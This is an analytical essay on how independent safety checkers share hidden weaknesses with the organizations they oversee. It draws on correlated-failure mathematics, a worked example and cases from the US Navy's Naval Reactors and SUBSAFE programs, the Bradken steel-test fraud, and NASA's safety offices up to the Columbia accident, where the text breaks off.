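# Independent safety organizations and the weaknesses they share with those they check

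## Hidden shared weaknesses and what a separate check can change

An independent safety organization is a team, office or agency that looks for dangers in other people's work and is separate from those people in command, funding, staff or legal status. Examples include nuclear regulators, aircraft certification authorities, accident investigators, the safety offices of space agencies and, more recently, the outside groups and government institutes that test AI models. Many of these bodies were created after an accident. Investigators found that the people who ran the work and the people who should have stopped it had the same blind spot, so a legislature or board changed the reporting lines so that safety staff no longer answered to the managers they checked.

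A check is any person, team or body whose job is to catch a danger that others have missed. Any check will sometimes fail, but adding a separate one is meant to help because two checks that fail for unrelated reasons will seldom fail together. Two groups that are separate on an organization chart may still fail for related reasons if they depend on the same budget, hire from the same small profession, or hold the same false belief about the machine. How much separation helps depends on which of these ties it cuts, what the checker loses along with them, and whether anyone has to listen when the checker objects.

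### Active failures and latent conditions

Much of the vocabulary here comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) divides the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, surgeons and control-room operators. Their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they can lie unnoticed for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. Reason compared them to pathogens in the body. He added that even a sound decision, such as a sensible economy, can create a latent condition.

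Reason's early evidence came from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had traced 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most came from maintenance or management decisions. The split is uncertain, since analysts assigned the causes after the event and anyone who looks for a management decision behind a failure can usually find one. Reason called the pathogen metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and thought it would come to nothing if people could recognize latent failures only in hindsight.

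James Reason became famous for the Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that the model took shape over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. Each layer of defense, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a trained operator or a procedure, is a slice of cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hazard reaches people only when holes in all the slices line up.

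*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes accidents in medicine as the result of holes that open at random in each slice and align by chance. If the holes are independent, four slices that each let through one hazard in ten will together let through one in ten thousand.

But holes can have a common cause, a single condition that makes two or more checks fail together. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality gives a surgical example in its glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*. To avoid operating on the wrong side of a patient, hospitals label x-ray films, have surgeons mark the site when they first meet the patient, and check the record and the mark again in the operating room. An emergency can weaken all three precautions at once, because a hurried technician may mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious, and the surgeon may first see the patient on the table.

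A budget cut acts slowly and affects many departments. Reason's 1990 paper traces how bad decisions at the top of a company affect the departments below. Operations ends up with too few staff and poor schedules, training produces workers who lack skills, maintenance does shoddy repairs, and procurement buys defective equipment. Each department sees a local problem. If the plant's inspectors are funded from the same budget, the cut that left a valve unrepaired may also have cancelled the inspection that would have found it.

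A mistaken belief shared by operators and overseers can also weaken a safety check, even when money is not a factor. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argued that layered defenses are so varied and spread out that only something equally widespread can undermine them all, and that the most likely candidate is an organization's culture. One of his cases is Chernobyl. In January 1986, the plant notified the Nuclear Safety Committee in Moscow that it intended to run an electrical test on its fourth reactor in April. The committee did not intervene, and the test ended in the explosion. The Soviet nuclear engineer Grigori Medvedev, whom Reason quotes, blamed 35 years in which people in the industry did not tell each other about accidents. This is only one insider's explanation, but it accounts for why overseers in a different city did not act, since without news of accidents they had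 as little reason to be afraid as the operators did.

### Why separate checks miss the same dangers

The mathematics of shared failure comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the versions would tend to fail together even if the teams never communicated.

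Their argument starts from a single input to the program. Of all the people who might have written the program, some share would have produced a version that fails on that input. Later writers call this share the input's difficulty. For one known input, separately written versions fail independently, so if 60% of possible programs fail on it, both programs fail in 36% of pairs. But difficulty varies between inputs, and nobody knows which input will come next. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard.

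Ignoring that term can cause a very large error. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails 580 times in 100,000. Squaring that rate predicts that two such programs will fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but the correct figure is 370.

Real programs behaved similarly. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Joint failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently. This reduced the benefit of redundancy, but voting groups of three were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. Some groups did worse than some single programs.

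Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller then extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods, so that an input hard for one team may be easy for another. Their result, written for two checks A and B, is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together across situations. It is positive when B also tends to miss the cases that A tends to miss, and zero when the two patterns are unrelated. It can be negative if B does best where A does worst, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

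The equation applies to inspectors and regulators as well as to software, but the covariance is harder to measure for human checks. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a system must succeed about 4,600 times in a row to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. No safety office faces thousands of comparable potential disasters with someone recording the outcomes, so people have to judge the covariance between two human checks from what the checks have in common.

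The word "independent" tends to obscure the difference between statistical and organizational independence. Two checks are statistically independent when a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Only then can their miss rates be multiplied to estimate how often both will miss. A checker is organizationally independent when it is separate in command, money, staff or law. Laws and reorganizations can create organizational independence, but whether statistical independence follows depends on the facts of each case.

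### A worked example

Suppose a plant has an inspection team and a review office, and a danger does harm only if both miss it. Ten percent of the time the plant is under a budget squeeze. In normal times each check misses 5% of dangers, and during a squeeze each misses 80%. Over the long run, then, each misses 12.5%:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%

Multiplying 12.5% by itself predicts that 1.6% of dangers will get past both. The true rate comes from working out the two periods separately:

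0.9 × (5% × 5%) + 0.1 × (80% × 80%) = 6.6%

The two checks miss the same danger about four times as often as predicted, and the gap of five percentage points is the covariance. Almost all of these joint misses happen during the squeeze. A third check with the same weakness would hardly help, because all three would still miss the same 5.1% of dangers.

If the review office had a protected budget and missed 5% of dangers regardless of the plant's finances, the pair would miss 12.5% × 5%, or about 0.6%, of dangers. That is less than a tenth of the earlier rate. These assumptions are the most favorable to separation.

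However, reviewers who have moved to another building usually hear less gossip, see fewer drafts and understand the equipment less well. Suppose the office now misses 30% of dangers, in good times and bad, up from 12.5% before the move. Its own record is much worse, yet the inspectors and the office together miss only 3.75% of dangers, down from 6.6%, because the office now catches most of what the squeezed inspectors let through.

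Separation makes matters worse only when the separated office misses more than 53% of dangers. That threshold is the chance that the old, dependent office would miss a danger the inspectors had already missed. An office's overall record is little help in estimating it.

Airbus used separately developed software in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against this for its 777, Littlewood and colleagues report, because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defense against errors in the requirements. Such an error would have affected every version of the software, even if the teams had worked separately.

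The plant's figures are invented, and they probably understate how many dangers the shared arrangement would miss. They are based on dangers arising at the same rate in a squeeze as at other times, but a squeeze that cuts inspection is likely to cut maintenance too. If a squeeze doubled the rate of new dangers, the two dependent checks would jointly miss nearly 12% of them. The example also leaves out any other weakness the checks might share.

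### What checker and checked can share

Independent safety organizations may in practice have a good deal in common with those they check. The shared dependencies that matter fall into six categories: command, money, people, information, methods and assumptions.

A safety organization and the organization it checks share command when the same superior can overrule or discourage both. One executive's deadline can then put pressure on both the engineers and their critics. They share money when one budget funds both, or when the checked organization pays the checker. After the loss of a space shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety offices got funding from the programs they oversaw. The two organizations share people when the checker's staff come from the checked organization, hope to work there later, or learned their trade from the same few teachers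 as the people they check.

Information is a slightly different kind of dependency, because a checker needs what the checked organization knows. The review office in the example cut off contact and missed 30% of everything as a result. But a reviewer with no other source, who sees only the project's summary of the measurements it chose to take, will miss whatever the project missed. The way to cut this dependency is to add another source, such as a right to inspect the equipment or run fresh tests.

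When a checker and the organization it checks share methods, such as a computer model or a test, they also share the blind spots of those methods. Shared assumptions are beliefs that neither side thinks to test, such as the safety of Soviet reactors. They can exist from the start because everyone trained in the same field, or they can develop through capture, in which a checker gradually adopts the interests or views of those it checks. A statute can change who commands and who pays within a year or so, but it has much less effect on what people were taught, which tests they know how to run and what they take for granted.

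A checker free of all six dependencies can still lack power to act, which is the legal or practical ability to stop, delay or change the work. The earlier review office with its protected budget misses only 5% of dangers. If managers act on only half of its warnings, the office in effect lets through 52.5% of dangers. The pair then fails on 6.6% of dangers, and the whole gain from separation is lost.

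Reason's 1990 paper draws on the sociologist Ron Westrum to describe how organizations neutralize warnings. Some punish or dismiss the person who raised the alarm. Others keep the observer employed but dispute the observation, which Westrum called encapsulation. A safety office with a good charter but no power to stop anything is easy to encapsulate. Even people who have that power may not use it. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but the group treasurer later said that "there was always something else more pressing."

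### Whether more checks make a system safer

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave reasons to think an extra safety check can do harm. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) critically summarizes the theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before operators can understand it. Safety devices are parts too, and they add interactions of their own. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and stopped the flow of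 coolant, and part of the core melted.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied this kind of reasoning to human checks in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that the extra guards US nuclear sites were adding in response to the September 11, 2001, attacks might reduce security.

Sagan described three dangers of adding backups. The first is that a backup can introduce a new common cause of failure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with spare engines, where each extra engine makes it less likely that all will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each extra guard is one more person who might be working for the attackers. The second danger is shirking, where each guard relaxes because they believe someone else will deal with the problem. The third is overconfidence, which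 Sagan called "overcompensation", where people who feel better protected take greater risks. All three dangers also apply to safety offices. Engineers who know that an outside reviewer will look at a design may check it less carefully, and managers may cite the reviewer's approval to justify a tighter schedule.

The strength of Sagan's argument depends on numbers he did not have. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depended on the assumed loss of effectiveness with each added guard. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. If each added guard instead multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.95, the force's overall effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond a dozen guards. No public data showed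 which assumption was closer to the truth, and Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged to find out. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes a lone traitor less dangerous.

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a guard force from Sagan's hypotheses. New common causes of failure made security fall as the force grew, and shirking worsened the decline. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the force more exposed to a common cause. A simulation like this can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but not how much real guards shirk.

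High-reliability theory offers a more hopeful answer. Its founders, researchers at Berkeley, studied organizations that did dangerous work with very few disasters, among them US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electric utility. They counted redundancy among the reasons for the good record. Reason's 1990 paper describes what the group saw when an air traffic controller had too many aircraft on the screen. Colleagues silently gathered, watched for trouble, pointed at it when they saw it, and left when the load eased, so the extra watchers were plainly not shirking. Such organizations also rehearse failures constantly and expect to make errors, which counters overconfidence. On this view, Sagan's mechanisms are bad habits that training and culture can limit.

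Dulac and colleagues reply that the Berkeley group had chosen to study systems that tolerate mistakes. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected. The technology was also stable and its operators understood it almost completely, which is seldom true of a new spacecraft. Dulac and colleagues also consider Perrow too pessimistic, because he treated redundancy as the only way to engineer safety. Designers can also remove a hazard, substitute a harmless material or simplify the system, and these measures often cost less than adding another layer of protection.

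The two schools disagree about whether disaster is avoidable. In *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations*, a study for the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, Matthews (2004) found that both nevertheless consider a strong safety organization and active management necessary, though perhaps not sufficient.

This sort of redundancy catches active failures, such as a colleague's slip or overload. The controllers around the screen could spot these because they had the same training and were looking at the same display. If the display itself had been wrong, it would have misled all of them.

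## Naval Reactors and the submarine safety program

The US Navy assigns different hazards on its nuclear submarines to different organizations. Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor, and a program called SUBSAFE is responsible for keeping seawater out of the hull and making sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia held up both as models for NASA, although SUBSAFE splits authority among three groups while Naval Reactors puts nearly all of it under one admiral.

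The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, which NASA began in August 2002 to learn from the submarine force, produced detailed descriptions of Naval Reactors and the submarine safety program, SUBSAFE. NASA (2002) covered SUBSAFE, and NASA (2003) covered Naval Reactors in a second volume. Navy officials checked the factual parts of both reports. NASA's team watched some audits and a training session, but much of what it reported was the Navy's own account of how the system worked. The team did not measure how often people followed the rules.

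### One admiral, many engineers

Naval Reactors is a joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy. It is responsible for naval reactors from research and design through construction, crew training, operation and maintenance to disposal. Hyman Rickover founded it in the late 1940s, while holding posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and ran it for 34 years. By law the director is now a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, which NASA called the longest chartered tenure in the military. The director can take nuclear matters directly to the Secretary of the Navy.

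In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 380 people at its headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. Two government-owned laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, employed about 5,500 more and worked only for Naval Reactors.

At Naval Reactors, technical authority, the power to set technical requirements and to waive them, belongs to the engineers who manage particular systems and components, such as valves or the reactor core, rather than to a separate safety office. The engineer who proposes an action is responsible for its safety, and so is that engineer's section head. One of the 25 sections, Reactor Safety and Analysis, carries out the formal accident analyses and comments on other people's proposals. Its director manages no equipment and so feels less pressure to trade technical requirements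 against cost. The section has no special veto, but it can appeal to the admiral when it loses an argument, as any other section can.

The more important separation is between the engineers and the people responsible for cost and schedule. Project officers oversee the work on particular ships. They report to the admiral, as the technical section heads do, but the lead section head decides technical questions after consulting them. In the shuttle program, the program manager decided, and the heads of engineering and safety could object or appeal but could not block the decision. Naval Reactors also does its own program management for reactor work, to keep budget and schedule pressure from affecting reactor safety.

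Inside Naval Reactors, this separation ends at the admiral, who is responsible for both delivering reactors and keeping them safe. NASA judged the arrangement closer to the shuttle program's than to SUBSAFE's. Other features reduce the temptation to cut corners. The admiral serves an eight-year term, so he or she will probably still be in charge when a bad shortcut comes to light. Engineers expect to remain responsible for their decisions for the rest of their careers. The laboratories' contractors receive a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early.

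### Written recommendations and dissent

Naval Reactors does its official business by letter. Staff may not take action by email, and they must document official phone calls in writing. A typical decision starts at a laboratory, where engineers must form a recommendation without first asking headquarters to agree. If someone at the laboratory objects, the recommendation must state the objection and explain why the engineers did not accept it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the engineers must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.

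At headquarters, one engineer takes charge of the recommendation, collects comments and writes a reply. Engineers in the other affected disciplines then review the reply, checking whether the action is sound in their own field and overall. The admiral gets a pink copy at the same time and can put the reply on hold. If the engineers and their section heads cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the admiral either decides or orders more analysis. Even then, Naval Reactors expects the laboratory to speak up if it sees a technical problem with the reply.

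Rickover defended the paperwork by saying that "nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments." A written dissent is also harder to isolate, which Westrum calls encapsulation, because it reaches the top with the objector's reasons attached. Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he had heard no differing opinions. The rules make managers responsible for having someone examine the question critically even when nobody disagrees.

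Much of the training draws on other organizations' disasters. Since 1996 Knolls has taught a three-hour seminar on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, in which staff study the failure of the rocket's O-ring seals and then discuss why managers need to seek out minority opinions. More than 5,000 people had taken it by May 2003, when 15 senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session. NASA had no regular, compulsory training in safety-critical decisions for its project teams. Naval Reactors also teaches the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor. Such training directly counters the silence about accidents that Medvedev blamed in the Soviet industry.

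Still, everyone involved depends on the same command and much the same education. The admiral interviews every headquarters engineer, and all of them spend six months at the same reactor school. The heads of field offices often return to headquarters for its top jobs. A Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board tests each ship's crew every year and reports to the ship's superiors as well as to Naval Reactors, but the director of Naval Reactors sets the standards it uses. If one of those standards were wrong, a crew could pass and still be in danger. The dissent rules would help only if someone in the program doubted the standard.

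The program gets some variety in its analysis from having two laboratories. One leads the design of a new reactor while the other reviews it, and different groups analyze the same design in different ways. Outsiders review much less of the program's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, reviews new naval designs with its advisory committee. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has made occasional reviews. NASA described external safety assessment of the propulsion plants as limited to the design reviews.

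NASA's team ranked reviewers on a six-step scale of independence. Inspectors who report to the project manager were at the bottom, and the General Accounting Office, which gets its money from one organization and examines another, was at the top. The safety section of Naval Reactors was third from the bottom, SUBSAFE's auditors were one step higher, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a step above them. The team noted that more independent reviewers often know less about the equipment, and called this the "independence dilemma." Naval Reactors has mostly chosen knowledge of the equipment over independence. The review office in the worked example faced the same trade-off.

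### SUBSAFE after the loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher, a nuclear submarine, sank on April 10, 1963. The Navy set up the SUBSAFE program that June and issued its certification rules in December. The program covers each submarine's pressure hull, the systems that contain or touch seawater, and the equipment a crew would need to recover from flooding. It does not cover reactors, weapons or fire. For each class of submarine, the Navy keeps books that list what the program covers, so a shipyard can look up whether the rules apply to a given valve.

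Three groups share authority over that equipment. Program managers run construction and overhauls and answer for cost and schedule. The Navy's ship design and engineering directorate is the technical authority and owns the requirements. A submarine safety and quality assurance division checks that everyone complies with them.

A program manager can choose only among options that the technical authority has found acceptable. To waive a requirement, the manager must apply formally to the technical authority. Tailoring the requirements to a particular project also needs the verification division's approval. The technical authority has delegated some decisions about defective parts to shipyards, within written limits.

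The Navy can keep waivers rare partly because of how it writes requirements. Its engineers look for the smallest set of requirements that will keep the submarine safe and that a shipyard can meet, and then they enforce all of them. NASA explained that the shuttle program set more ambitious requirements, knowing that some designs would fall short, and that the program manager signed a waiver for each shortfall. A dangerous waiver is hard to notice when waivers are routine.

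To prove compliance, shipyards must supply objective quality evidence, the Navy's term for recorded facts about a part based on observation, measurement or testing. Auditors visit the organizations that do the work to check their procedures, and they audit each submarine when it is new and after a major overhaul. In an overhaul audit, they sample the records broadly and trace at least three critical components in depth. Headquarters auditors leave overhauls shorter than six months to the shipyard's own quality staff and the fleet.

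The auditors have real power. The Navy must resolve some of their findings before a submarine can start its trials, and it can forbid a submarine in service to dive if the submarine has not met its inspection requirements. NASA summed this up as "no certification, no submarine" and thought it made SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure.

Cutbacks tested the program in the early 1990s, when submarine orders fell from five a year to one every two years and the Navy closed four shipyards. By 1998 the command that houses SUBSAFE was losing about 750 engineers a year. It got permission to hire more engineers than it had positions for, so that older staff could train the new ones before leaving. Program managers still could not trade safety requirements for savings. This is encouraging, but NASA's account gives no before-and-after figures for defects or missed inspections.

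The separation developed slowly and was not always complete. The Navy created the audit division only in 1985, 22 years after Thresher sank. From 1986 to 1988 a senior group reviewed the program because incidents at shipyards suggested that people were losing their focus on safety. When NASA's team visited in 2002, Rear Admiral Phil Davis headed both the directorate that contained the auditors and the office that bought new submarines. The organization chart showed separate reporting lines, one to the Chief of Naval Operations and the other to an assistant secretary of the Navy, but both passed through Davis. By February 2003 different officers held the two posts.

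### What the reactor record proves

By 2003 Naval Reactors had installed reactors in 210 ships and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. The program had 103 reactors then, so the total was growing by up to about 100 a year and must be much larger now. This record covers only reactor accidents, and two nuclear submarines, USS Thresher and USS Scorpion, sank in the 1960s.

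By 2003, naval reactors had run for 5,400 reactor-years without an accident, which puts a rough upper limit on the accident rate. If accidents happened at random, on average once every 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be about 5%, so the record is fairly strong evidence that the true rate was lower. But for a fleet of 103 reactors, one accident per 1,800 reactor-years would mean one about every 17 years, which few people would call safe. Naval reactors may well be far safer than this, though the record could not show it. The calculation also treats 27 different plant designs as if they were one.

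In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office spent 14 months reviewing the program's environmental, health and safety practices, with full access to staff and records. Its investigators read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 event reports from nine prototype reactors on land. Most of the events were trivial, such as blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training. The investigators told Congress they had found no significant deficiencies. This is better evidence than a count of zero major failures, because outsiders examined things that had gone slightly wrong. However, program staff had written the event reports, and the investigators looked mainly at laboratories and prototypes, not at submarines at sea.

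Even if the record is as good as it looks, its cause is hard to identify because Naval Reactors combines several unusual features in one organization. It picks its people carefully and trains them for a long time. It has few suppliers, many of which depend on the Navy for much of their business, and it has had stable, long-term relationships with its main contractors. It changes a design only when it sees a clear benefit, so its engineers work with technology they know well. No other navy runs the same reactors with a conventional safety office, so there is no direct comparison. Civilian and Army reactors have had accidents, but they differed in design, crews and purpose as well as in management.

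The reactors' design may explain much of Naval Reactors' safety record. NASA pointed out that naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly when something goes wrong, so a failure is unlikely to lead quickly to major damage. In Perrow's terms, they are loosely coupled. People have much less time to respond to failures in the shuttle or in a submarine's other systems. An organization that copied Naval Reactors' dissent rules but lacked equipment with similar margins might benefit much less from them.

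### The Bradken castings

SUBSAFE's separate offices turned out to share a weakness. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken acquired in 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. Shipbuilders used the castings to make hulls, and the Navy set minimum strength and toughness requirements so that the steel would not fail in events such as a collision.

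Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed the results of many castings that had failed its tests. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) counts more than 240 productions of steel with falsified results over 32 years, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy. Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results* gives the dates in her plea agreement as 1985 to 2017. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Bradken counts at least 50 batches but covers only 2009 to 2017. Thomas was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

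NASA reported approvingly in 2002 that oversight of submarine construction extended into the supply chain. It said that the shipbuilder Electric Boat audited its critical suppliers intensively, that Navy supervisors at the shipyard oversaw Electric Boat, and that a Defense Department agency inspected selected suppliers. By then Thomas had been falsifying results at the foundry for 17 years. As far as the published records show, nobody outside the foundry caught it. The Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) credits the discovery to a laboratory employee who noticed altered test cards in May 2017.

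The department's documents do not describe what checks had been done at the foundry by the shipbuilders or the Navy. The shipbuilders and the Navy most likely relied on the foundry's test results. Their auditors had different employers and bosses, so they were organizationally independent, but any of them who traced a hull casting back to Tacoma would have found a complete record with the same false passing number. Some shipyards did test incoming metal. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, for instance, used nondestructive methods on critical materials, but measuring toughness usually requires breaking a sample.

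The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" and said Thomas believed that in some way she knew better than the people who set the standards. In effect, she was granting waivers herself. Under SUBSAFE, a foundry that wanted to sell weaker steel would have needed an exception from the Navy. The rules on exceptions were strict, but the Navy could not apply them to a shortfall that nobody had reported.

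The weak steel was also a latent condition. The toughness requirement exists for collisions and similar events, so years of ordinary voyages would have given little sign of the problem. After the discovery, Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but misleadingly suggested that fraud had not caused them, which hindered the Navy's investigation. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the risk to 30 submarines, and it was monitoring some of the parts.

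Bradken agreed to create positions to oversee laboratory tests, set up an audit and risk committee, and install a laboratory information system with controls against fraud. These changes should make the foundry's data harder to falsify, but the data would still come from the foundry. The Navy could also have some castings retested elsewhere. Since about half the castings were substandard, an honest retest of five chosen at random would have found at least one substandard casting about 97% of the time.

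## NASA's safety offices after Challenger and Columbia

By 2002, when it began studying the Navy's submarine programs, NASA had already reorganized its safety work after two fatal accidents, the Apollo 1 fire and the loss of Challenger. The loss of Columbia in 2003 forced it to try again. The reorganizations gave safety staff new titles and reporting lines, but until at least 2003 most of their funding came from the programs they were checking.

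### From the Apollo fire to Challenger

In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of up to nine people who review NASA's safety studies and plans and advise its administrator. As many as four members could be NASA employees, and NASA supplied the panel's staff. Congress also required separate safety and reliability offices at headquarters and at the field centers that ran human spaceflight, including Johnson in Houston, Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy in Florida.

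The shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on January 28, 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before realizing that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference held the day before launch between NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, and there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware.

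The commission thought a working safety program might have prevented the accident, because Marshall already had the data that showed the danger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments. Engineers found a problem with these seals on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but from the tenth flight to Challenger's, the 25th, they found erosion or leaking gas on more than half. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance, said that with the figures properly assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you," but nobody had analyzed the trend.

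Better reporting lines would not have fixed all of these problems. In 1983 the shuttle program stopped requiring Marshall to send it reports of flight safety problems and trends. Martin Raines, the director of safety at Johnson, had proposed the change, and he later said the old requirements had not been productive once the shuttle was operational. Managers had begun to think of shuttle flights as routine, and for the same reason NASA let several of its safety offices shrink as the flight rate rose. The advisory panel had looked into brakes, tires, spare parts and booster nozzles, but the commission found no sign that it had ever examined the joints.

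### A new office and the old budget

The Rogers Commission asked for a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of its other programs. NASA opened such an office in July 1986. Its head reported to the administrator, but the safety staff at the field centers reported to their center directors. The Columbia board concluded that the office never had the direct authority the commission intended.

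Four years after the Challenger accident, the General Accounting Office reported in *Space Program Safety* (1990) that the safety organizations at NASA's field centers had about $124 million that year. More than 90% came from the project offices they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. The safety director at Johnson Space Center had warned headquarters that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity."

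The auditors found no case in which this funding had made a safety office less effective, but Johnson officials described one that came close. They said the space station project office had significantly underfunded safety work and refused a request for more money, so they paid for what they called a minimal program with money from elsewhere. Safety managers at the Goddard center said they had never had funding problems and did not feel less independent.

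GAO recommended that the headquarters safety office control the checkers' funding. NASA refused. Its best reason was that project managers who no longer paid for safety might leave it to someone else, a version of the shirking that Sagan described among guards. NASA also argued that competing for funds made the safety offices set priorities, and that central funding would need many more administrators. GAO replied that only the checkers' $124 million needed to move, and that project managers could keep most of the $500 million or more that NASA spent on safety and quality, including the money for all the work their contractors did. That seems to me a good answer to the shirking argument, but NASA was not persuaded and did not change the funding.

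The Columbia board later overstated GAO's criticism. It quoted GAO as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization," but GAO used those words in its letter to summarize the Rogers Commission's view of NASA before Challenger. GAO itself found that the center safety offices were "not entirely independent."

### Reassurance in 1996, warnings in 1999 and 2002

In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor would provide "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA would keep "insight" through reviews and performance measures. NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones moved into management roles. NASA's safety staff, who relied on the shuttle program for funding, now also relied on the contractor for much of their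 information.

Outside reviewers saw little wrong at first. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported in November 1996 that streamlining the shuttle program had not inadvertently created unacceptable risks. In a review of shuttle management, the panel thought the arrangement worked well, probably because the managers had known and trusted one another for over a decade. GAO reported the same year that information about risk was flowing freely. Its auditors had traced how NASA handled one recent hardware problem, but they also relied on what shuttle managers and safety representatives told them, and some of those people were worried about the coming contract and budget cuts.

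These reviewers may have been right about 1996, since the Columbia board thought the contract took several years to cause harm. But a system that works because its managers have spent ten years together is fragile when the agency is about to reorganize and cut staff, and a favorable review can become outdated when conditions change.

After several close calls, NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team in 1999. The team found that the program was using past success to justify greater risk, that the desire to save money was weakening its ability to manage risk, and that the safety organization was not independent enough. In July 2002 a task force supported by RAND, a research institute, reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. It suggested giving that role to an office that would hold one of three "keys" to every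 launch. NASA and the operating contractor would hold the other two, and any of the three could stop a launch by withholding its key.

The Columbia board called the third key an imperfect solution. It would certainly have given its holder the power to act that had been missing, but it probably would not have stopped Columbia's launch. The holder would have needed a reason to refuse, and nobody at the readiness review raised the hazard that later destroyed the shuttle.

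### The silence about the foam

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. On February 1, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air got in through the damage and melted the wing's structure from inside. All seven astronauts died.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem that technicians could fix after landing. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same area of the tank had hit one of the boosters. The program went ahead with the next flight on a rationale that the head of Columbia's mission management team later called "lousy" in an email.

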